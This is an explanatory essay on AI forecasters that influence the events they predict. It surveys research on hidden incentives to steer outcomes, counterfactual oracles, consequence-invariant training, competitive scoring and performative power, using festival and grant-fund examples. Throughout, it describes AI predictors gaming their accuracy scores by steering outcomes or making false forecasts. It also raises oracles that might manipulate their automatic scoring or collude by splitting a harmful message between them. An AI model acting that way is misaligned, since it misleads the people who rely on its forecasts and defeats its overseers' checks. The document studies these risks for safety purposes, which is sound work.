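In the festival example, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 0, not the self-consistent 0.4, because rare sell-outs are easier to predict. This assumes that all fans read the same model. Suppose instead that only some of them use it, while the rest act on a forecast of 0.4 from elsewhere:

| Share of fans who use the model | Forecast with the best score | Share of festivals that sell out | Expected Brier score (0.24 for an honest forecast) |
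|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3995 | 40.0% | 0.2400 |
| 20% | 0.3875 | 39.9% | 0.2399 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 38.8% | 0.2388 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 32.0% | 0.2320 |
| 100% | 0 | 20.0% | 0.2000 |

The reward for steering grows much faster than the audience. A model with half the fans can improve its score through steering by only about 0.001, compared with 0.04 for a model with all of them.

The table treats all the model's answers as one policy with one score. If a million fans each get a separate answer and training scores each answer only on its own error, the incentive almost disappears. One answer can move the probability of a sell-out by at most half a millionth, so the best-scoring answer is only about 0.00000005 below the honest one. But that movement also affects the scores of the other 999,999 answers about the same festival. If training counts those scores too, the effects add up, and the incentive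 is as large as it would be for a single public forecast.

Developers can also accidentally reward steering when they choose between finished versions. Suppose version A forecasts a 0.4 chance that a festival will sell out, and version B, because of an ordinary fault, forecasts 0.3. If all fans use A one year and B the next, 35% of festivals sell out in B's year, so B's forecast is too low. But B scores 0.23 and A scores 0.24, where lower is better, so a company that keeps the version with the better score will keep the faulty one.

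If the company instead gives each version to half the fans in the same year, 37.5% of festivals sell out. A then scores 0.235 and B scores 0.24, so the company keeps A. Both versions forecast the same festivals, so B gains no advantage over A by making them easier to predict. Experiments that switch a whole market on and off are therefore good for measuring a model's influence but bad for choosing the most accurate model.

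### Early experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether training reveals such an incentive. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore reduce its later errors by making a larger one now.

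Ordinary training passed the test because each update reduced only the current error. Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this method, learners often began to sacrifice current accuracy. This happened especially in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that benefits from doing so. The populations consisted of candidate models, so the experiment concerns how many models developers search through, not how many people read the forecasts.

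A second test had a learner play against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward in the next round by more. The researchers set the algorithms to optimize only the immediate reward, but one of them, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. It had learned a correlation between cooperating and higher reward, which arose because a learner that is cooperating now has usually cooperated in the previous round too. Training only for short-term rewards may therefore not keep an incentive hidden.

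The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both readers' interests and which readers stayed. Selection among 20 recommenders made their predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive. Because the researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, the simulation shows that selection can amplify steering but not how often this happens on real platforms.

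One remedy, context swapping, moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefited from its steering. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but did not work for the news recommender.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways steering could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not affect, might also behave differently once it knows that its forecasts can affect events. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly notes that several policies can fit the same historical data equally well but behave differently in new situations.

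Hudson also mentions economic competition. If customers move to the company whose forecasts most often came true, competition rewards steering even if no company's training does. This pressure should grow with use, because a forecaster with few readers can do little to make its forecasts come true.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, a system that answers questions but can earn a score only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from people, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. If people see the answer, the score is zero whatever happens, so the oracle cannot improve its score by influencing them. Its best answer is therefore a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it.

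They tested this with 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the published forecast. One company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle published a forecast of 6, the company would earn 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast, or 7.8. The oracle would have had to publish a forecast of 10.5 to be correct. It learned to predict profits accurately for the erased cases, but its public forecasts remained wrong.

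Erasing a forecast for only a few of its many users does not remove its influence on the outcome. Suppose a company hides the festival forecast from a random 1% of fans, who then act as fans did before forecasts existed. The other 99% still react, so the erased answers are scored on outcomes that the visible answers have changed. Repeated training on those scores leads to a forecast of about 0.396, not the 0.2 that would be correct if nobody had read one. Comparing whole versions of the model on these scores would also reward steering through the visible answers again.

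Armstrong and O'Rorke identified a small version of this problem. They warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The developer of a widely used model would have to hide every answer about a particular festival. If two companies each did this for a random 1% of festivals, both forecasts would be missing for only one festival in 10,000. Even then, fans could read last week's articles that quoted an earlier forecast.

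Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. They warn that two such oracles could each give a harmless part of a harmful message. They suggest scoring the first answer before asking the second oracle, but this is impractical with many users, because a forecast about June can't be scored until June, and by then the model may have answered millions of other questions.

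Heitzig objects that counterfactual questions concern the wrong world, because people who have read an answer are no longer in a world where nobody read it. This is a serious problem for a founder who wants to know whether investors will provide money after seeing the forecast, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. For example, a forecast of the damage a flood will do if nobody acts is useful because people can then prevent it.

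*Counterfactual Planning* also describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model. Companies would not need to hide real answers from anyone, but the oracle would need to predict what happens without its forecasts. After years of wide use, it would have little recent evidence for this.

The automatic scoring is another weak point. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* discusses how anyone could protect it from a system much more intelligent than its designers.

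### Keeping the effects of forecasts out of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what the model's deployed outputs cause. The model is trained on a fixed dataset to give the probabilities that this evidence supports. The rule also covers the choice between saved versions of a model, so it would prohibit the comparison that favoured the faulty festival forecast.

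The model can still predict the consequences of its own forecasts. Developers can ask how likely a festival is to sell out if the system announces a probability of 0.4, and can include small experiments on such effects in the dataset. But they must not reward the model because the consequences were convenient or made its forecasts more accurate.

The rule is less clear about new data that the model has already influenced. The paper's introduction says that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors. A later remark allows observed effects into a larger dataset for the next training run, but only as ordinary records. The two statements are compatible if "selection" means choosing or rewarding predictors for their effects, which would still allow predictors to learn what happened.

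On that reading, the rule permits the retraining that raised the festival forecast from 0.2 to 0.4, because each version learned the true share of sell-outs and none earned a reward for increasing it. Under the rule, the company could also test ten candidates on last year's festivals, which no candidate could have changed, but it could not release the candidates in ten countries and keep the one with the best results. Consequence-invariant training can therefore remove the incentive to steer while the model's influence continues to build up in the data.

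Bengio and colleagues assume that the process producing the data is neutral, and exclude datasets that someone designed to cause a particular outcome. Data shaped by an earlier model fall between these cases, because nobody designed them to cause an outcome but they still reflect the model's forecasts. The paper's method of labelling sources could help, because it would record a newspaper's forecast as a claim by that newspaper on a certain date. A successor could then learn that the forecast came before the ticket rush. The method would help less if the newspaper did not mention that the forecast came from an AI.

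### Does harm require many coordinated errors?

Even without a reward for steering, training might produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for harms that require many errors in the same direction. Their theorem gives a limit:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ largest dangerous share × enrichment factor

The dangerous share is the proportion of harmful predictors among those with similar training error before training begins. The enrichment factor is the most that training can multiply this share. If one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. According to the paper, nobody can directly calculate either quantity in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing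 to find them would not prove the estimate right.

One example is a predictor that checks whether a mental-health chatbot's replies are safe. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the chance that a given predictor makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. Assuming independence makes an enormous difference for a widely used model. If all 100 users have nearly the same conversation, the harm requires only 100 different errors, and the chance is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If a single misunderstanding causes all the errors, the chance is 1%. The chance depends on how many separate mistakes the harm requires, and that number can stay the same as the number of users grows.

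The paper does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, or interactions between several predictors. A mistaken forecast that a bank will fail could therefore cause a run on it without contradicting the theorem. The company would still need to limit the damage from shared errors.

The proposed system also has a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much. But many answers that each pass this check can together raise the odds far more. If each answer multiplies the odds of a bank run by 1.001, 5,000 answers multiply them by about 148 and raise the probability from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a shared risk budget for all the answers, but a system that checks each conversation separately could not enforce one.

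Critics might also worry that a capable model will develop goals of its own during training. The paper argues that such a model would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that consequence-invariant training does not directly encourage them. This argument is more convincing when the harm requires a long plan with many different decisions than when one false belief affects millions of similar answers.

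### Giving a range that the oracle cannot choose

When an event has several self-consistent forecasts, Bengio and colleagues would have a program outside the model choose one using written rules that people can audit, perhaps favouring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Heitzig would replace that choice with a fixed rule for reporting a set of probabilities.

For simple questions, the result can be an interval. One end is the probability if the oracle gives no answer. The other is the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by starting from that probability and repeatedly updating. For the festival, the interval is 0.2 to 0.4. This requires that higher forecasts never lower the probability, that the probability has no sudden jumps, and that the reaction to a range always falls among the reactions to the individual numbers in it.

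The fixed rule removes the oracle's choice but not its influence. Heitzig intends this, because people consult an oracle to act on its answer. A million people who read "0.2 to 0.4" may still buy more tickets than they otherwise would have.

The rule can also be very sensitive to the starting estimate. In the earlier S-shaped example, the self-consistent forecasts were about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. The oracle reports 0.15 to 0.45 if the probability without an answer is 0.45, but 0.55 to 0.85 if that probability is 0.55. A small error or bias in the estimate could give all users a very different answer, even though the oracle follows the rule exactly.

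Wide use makes this estimate harder to check, because fewer events happen without a forecast. Heitzig lists a related problem as unsolved, which is that outcomes show only how people react to the answer they received. Heitzig also offers a wider set that includes every self-consistent forecast, from 0.15 to 0.85 in this example. This set is more even-handed between the possible futures but less informative.

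### Making predictors compete

Hudson starts with one person who asks a predictor what would happen under each possible action and then chooses an action. Suppose the person's preferred outcome has a 50% chance under the first action and a 25% chance under the second. Accurate predictions have a better expected score under the second action, because the outcome is less uncertain. By falsely reporting a 20% chance under the first action, the predictor can lead the person to choose the second. This raises its expected logarithmic score, where higher is better, from −0.69 to −0.56.

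Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors and giving each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If an action makes the outcome easier for everyone to predict, the gains cancel, so a predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rivals about the chosen action. The side-by-side test of the two festival models avoided rewarding steering for the same reason.

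With suitable decision rules, the person learns the true probabilities for the best action and chooses it. Hudson proves this assuming that all predictors know the same true probabilities and that each treats the others' forecasts as fixed. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, can guarantee this result.

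Hudson's later experiments showed that models can learn to steer. Small models predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and training took account of how their forecasts affected the choice of action. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but, after early progress, much less accurate across all actions. With competitive scoring, accuracy kept improving and the decision-maker got better results. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The researchers deliberately rewarded steering in these toy problems, so the results do not show how often a commercial forecaster would learn it.

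The two competing predictions can come from the same model. In one version of the experiment, random changes to the network produced two different forecasts, and training held one fixed while improving the other. This worked well, so shared training does not automatically make the method fail.

Shared training could still make competition a weaker safeguard. Two identical predictors always score zero against each other, whether they are honest or not. If both had another reason to steer events, neither would lose points by doing so, whereas an independent, honest rival would gain points by exposing the error. Models from different companies may not be fully independent either, since they often make the same mistakes.

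The method also needs someone who chooses between defined actions. A city could ask competing models what would happen if it closed one bridge or another, but no one makes a single choice for a million drivers who pick their routes separately. Forecasters could instead predict travel times for each possible share of drivers who switch roads, so that the forecast wouldn't depend on how drivers react to it. This would require them to answer conditional questions well, which AI forecasters have struggled to do.

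## How should an estimate of a predictor's influence account for scale?

An estimate of influence compares the actual world with one in which something about the predictor is different, and the answer depends on what is different. Suppose a government opens a fund for heat-pump grants every January, and a million households ask the same AI model whether the money will run out by June. The model gives a high probability, and some households apply because of it. There are at least four ways to measure how much the model influenced the fund:

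| What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| One household gets a different forecast | Everyone else's forecast |
| Every household gets a different forecast | Other forecasters, and the effects of earlier years' forecasts |
| The company withdraws the model | Other models, and the articles and records that the model has already influenced |
| The model is gone, and later models train on data without its traces | Only what never depended on the model |

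An ordinary trial measures the effect of changing one household's forecast, while aggregate influence is the effect of changing every household's forecast at once. Withdrawing the model may have a smaller effect than changing all its forecasts, because households can ask another company's model and get much the same answer.

A model's influence can also persist after the model is withdrawn. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that reminded people to sleep in order to reduce late-night use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended, because the recommendation algorithm had learned from what people did during the campaign. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which the social network X's feed algorithm moved users' political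 opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after the algorithm was turned off. A company that withdrew a forecasting model and saw little change could therefore wrongly conclude that the model never had much influence.

Epidemiologists make similar distinctions because a vaccine can also protect people who don't receive it. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* uses definitions by Hudgens and Halloran. Of these, the overall effect, which compares whole communities under different vaccination programmes, is the closest to a forecaster's aggregate influence.

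### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change people by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the group of people, |U| is the number of people in it, and Σ adds up the results for each person u.
- F is the set of changes the firm could make, and f is one of them.
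- z(u) describes a person as things are now, and z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm made the change f.
- dist measures how different those two descriptions are.
- E takes the average over anything that depends on chance.
- sup selects the largest result that any change in F could produce.

In the grant example, z(u) could be a household's probability of applying. Suppose the model now forecasts 80%, and the company could publish 50% or 20% instead. If the 50% forecast would change households' probabilities by an average of 0.2 percentage points and the 20% forecast by 0.5 points, the company's performative power is 0.5 points.

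Performative power measures what a firm could do, even if it has not done it, so testing any one change in F gives a lower bound on that power. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a study of search advertising, in which showing an advert in first place instead of second raised its clicks per display by 0.0048, or 21%. They also proved an upper bound, proportional to performative power, on how much a firm can improve its predictions by steering people instead of just learning about them.

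They then examined monopoly and competition in a model where people adapt to a firm's rule, as when video makers change their videos so that a platform will promote them. People adapt only if the effort is worth no more to them than the service's advantage over their best alternative. If promotion is worth $100 to a video maker and another outlet is worth $70, the platform can induce changes that cost the video maker at most $30. Without the other outlet, the limit would be $100, so a monopoly has the most power. Personalisation increases power further. A single rule has no effect on people who already satisfy it, but with a separate rule for each person, the platform can push everyone to their limit.

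Competition can reduce a firm's performative power to zero. Hardt and colleagues proved that this happens in equilibrium when two firms offer identical services and people choose whichever has the easier rule, because neither firm can demand more of its users without losing them.

That result is less reassuring for forecasts, because households have no reason to switch models if they all give the same answer. In a case from the paper that fits forecasts better, people choose at random among ten equal firms. Each firm has a tenth of a monopolist's power, but all ten would together have a monopolist's full power if they made the same change. Hardt and colleagues were thinking of firms that collude, but AI models from different companies often make the same errors, so they could have the same combined effect without any agreement.

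Performative power averages the size of the changes in individual users, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on a shared outcome. Suppose the forecast makes half of a million households 0.5 percentage points more likely to apply for a grant from a shared fund, and the other half 0.5 points less likely. Performative power is 0.5 points, but the expected number of applications stays the same. If all the households become 0.5 points more likely to apply, performative power is still 0.5 points, but the expected number of applications rises by 5,000. Whether those applications exhaust the fund depends on how much money is left.

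One way to extend the measure is to let U be a set of events instead of people. If each u is a different grant fund and z(u) is its probability of running out, the formula gives the largest average change in that probability. This includes the effect of any competition between households, but measuring it requires changing the forecasts for whole funds.

### An experiment on search engines

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They built a browser extension that could rearrange search results before the page appeared. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid adverts or shopping boxes, sometimes along with a swap. Eighty-five people used it between September 2023 and January 2024, producing 56,971 clicks, 45,625 of them usable. Almost 99% were on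 Google.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. It lost more than half its clicks when the extension moved it down two places. On pages with a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and displaying adverts and boxes together reduced its clicks by 66%. Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks on average, even if Google had ranked it second or third. A search engine that judged its rankings only by clicks could therefore find support for several different rankings.

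The researchers then estimated how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. In their hypothetical case, 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. They assumed that a change in the ranking would reduce those clicks by about 53%, a cautious average for the two positions. Multiplying the three numbers shows that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's visitors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a firm needs both a large share of the traffic and a large effect on each user to have this kind of power.

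The percentages may not apply to all search users, because the researchers recruited the participants personally or by email, and only about 600 of the searches were on Bing. The percentages are also little evidence of how strongly people react to forecasts, because a ranking influences what people notice first, while a forecast has to change what they do after reading it. Multiplying reach by the effect on each user is still a useful start. It works well for clicks because one person's click has almost no effect on another's. Households applying for the same grants do affect each other, so an estimate for the fund needs more steps.

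### Building an estimate

Suppose each high forecast raises the probability that the fund runs out by 0.0000002, or one in five million. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Step | Calculation | Increase in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 0.0000002 |
| A million answers | × 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| Displacement | × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Feedback into successor models | ÷ (1 − 0.3) | about 0.14 |

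Displacement halves the total because every applicant needs an installer's survey, and half of the extra applicants take appointments that others would have used. Successor models that learn from the results of this and similar funds raise their forecasts, which leads more households to apply. The coefficient for this feedback, β, is 0.3.

Changing every answer this year therefore has an effect of 0.1. Withdrawing the model has an effect of only 0.05 if half the households would get the same forecast elsewhere. The effect of 0.14 compares a world with the model and its successors to one without the model, its traces or a replacement. It also assumes that every new version pushes the forecast up by the same amount.

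Mistakes in the inputs change the result by different amounts:

| Correction to the estimate | Effect this year | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Half as many answers, or half the effect per answer | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| No displacement | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Displacement of 90% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| No feedback | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Small errors in several inputs can combine into a large error in the estimate. The lasting effect is 0.27 if the number of answers, the effect of each, the share that remains after displacement and β are all 20% higher than estimated, and 0.07 if all four are 20% lower.

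The inputs may also depend on each other. If successors learn only from outcomes, β is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the forecast. An effect of 0.1 and a β of 0.3 then imply that the model's push raised the forecast by about 33 points. Without displacement, the same push would have an effect of 0.2, so β would be 0.6 and the lasting effect 0.5, instead of the 0.29 in the table. A researcher who corrects the estimate of displacement should therefore also correct β.

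The largest error can come from multiplying one answer's effect by a million, because the fund, like the cinema campaign, has a threshold. It runs out only if applications exceed a limit. Suppose each high forecast makes a household 0.5 points more likely to apply, which produces 5,000 extra applications, or 2,500 after displacement. Their effect depends on how many applications the fund would otherwise expect and how much that number varies:

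| Expected applications without the push | Standard deviation | Chance of running out without the push | Chance with the push | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 10,000 | 50% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 20,000 below the limit | 10,000 | 2% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 1,250 below the limit | 1,000 | 11% | 89% | 0.79 |

Multiplying the effect of one answer by a million and halving the result gives nearly the right total when expected applications are at the limit. When applications vary little and are just below the limit, the same calculation gives 0.46, but the correct total is 0.79.

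### Measuring reach and uptake

A company could measure reach from its usage logs by grouping differently worded questions about the same fund, though this would not count people who read the forecast in a newspaper. The total number of users is a poor substitute. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly users. The model would reach about 900,000 people if one in a thousand of them asked about the fund, but only about 900 if one in a million did.

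A trial could measure uptake by giving the forecast to a random group of households and counting applications. The researchers would need to know what people did after the conversation, which a chat log often doesn't record. Some users do report back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of language models, describes people who treat the AI's plans and predictions as authoritative, then return for further instructions. These cases show that some people follow AI very closely, but not how closely a typical user does.

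Existing logs may not be enough to estimate uptake without a trial. If the model gives high forecasts only for popular funds, households that see a high forecast would have been more likely to apply anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if the same facts always produce the same forecast, researchers may be unable to separate the forecast's effect from that of the facts behind it.

Some randomness in the answers would help. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes recording both what a user saw and an alternative the algorithm could have shown, along with their relative probabilities. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a developer could also generate and store a forecast that the household didn't see. If similar households got 70% or 80% by chance, comparing their later behaviour would show the effect of the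 extra 10 points. This measures only the effect of changing one answer. Measuring displacement, or the effect of changing everyone's answer, still requires an experiment on whole markets or events.

### Outages and staggered releases

Researchers have used ChatGPT outages, which briefly withdrew the model, to study trading, but outages are not always random. ICTbusiness reports that problems with Claude clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. If households rush to ask about the fund on the day its money nearly runs out and the model fails under the load, a researcher might attribute the effects of the rush to the outage.

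Outages are also too short to show much about slow decisions, since a household that wants a heat pump can ask again the next day. People's reactions on social media don't show how a typical user would behave either. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* used Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 to study reliance on AI, but people who discuss an outage online are probably among the heaviest users.

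Staggered releases can show the effects of a longer change. Suppose a company releases a new version that gives higher forecasts for grant funds than the old one, first in Denmark in March and then in Norway in June. If the share of funds that run out between March and June rises by more in Denmark than in Norway, the difference estimates the effect of changing everyone's forecast. Ideally, the company should choose the order of countries at random, because otherwise it might start where demand is already growing. The comparison also fails if the new version changes something else that matters, such as how well it helps people fill in application forms.

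### Estimating the feedback coefficient

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate β if the world otherwise stays the same:

β = (third forecast − second forecast) / (second forecast − first forecast)

If three successive versions give similar grant funds average probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.43, β is the second change divided by the first, 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. The developer can then calculate that the forecasts will settle at about 0.44, without waiting for more versions. If training penalises large predictions with strength δ, the developer must multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get β.

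The formula works because subtracting one forecast from the next removes everything that stays constant, but the subtraction doesn't remove a trend. If rising energy prices add 2 points to the third forecast, bringing it to 0.45, the estimate of β rises to 0.5 and the implied multiplier from 1.4 to 2. Better training methods can cause the same problem, so the calculation is most reliable when the developer retrains the same type of model in the same way.

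Even if the developer has results from 2,400 funds a year, random error would typically put each new forecast off by about one point and the estimate of β off by about 0.14. Combining more kinds of event reduces this error, but it doesn't remove a trend that affects them all.

Gao and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the data respond to a model by making small changes to the model. A company could raise its forecasts by 2 points for a random half of its grant funds. If the next model's forecasts were 0.6 points higher for that half, β would be 0.3. Energy prices would not distort the result because they affect both halves. But reliably detecting that difference would take more than 200,000 funds, so the approach is more practical for a video platform with millions of predictions than for forecasts of public events. It would also deliberately make some forecasts less accurate, and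 users should know about this.

### What developers publish

Outsiders can find only part of the information they would need:

| Input | What is public | What is generally missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Total users, for some companies | How many people ask about the same event, and what forecasts they get |
| Uptake | Experiments by outside researchers | What users do afterwards, and the results of companies' own trials |
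| Displacement | Studies of other kinds of advice | Tests of AI forecasts on whole markets or events |
| Effect of withdrawal | Dates of major outages and releases | How many people lost access while seeking a forecast, and where they went instead |
| Feedback | The size and general sources of training data, for some models | How much of the data repeats or reflects earlier forecasts |

Researchers who study social media have similar problems. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) lists algorithm settings, training data and the design of platforms' own experiments among the things outsiders don't know.

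Outsiders could collect some of the missing data. To get the forecasts needed to calculate β, they could ask each new version the same questions and save the answers before the company retires it. They could also adapt the browser extension for chatbots, so that it randomly hides some forecasts from volunteers and records what they do next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues protected participants' privacy by recording the position of each click but not the search.

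An extension can measure a forecast's effect on each volunteer, but only the company can count how many other people received the same forecast. The company could publish that number and the average forecast for each widely discussed event without revealing any conversation.
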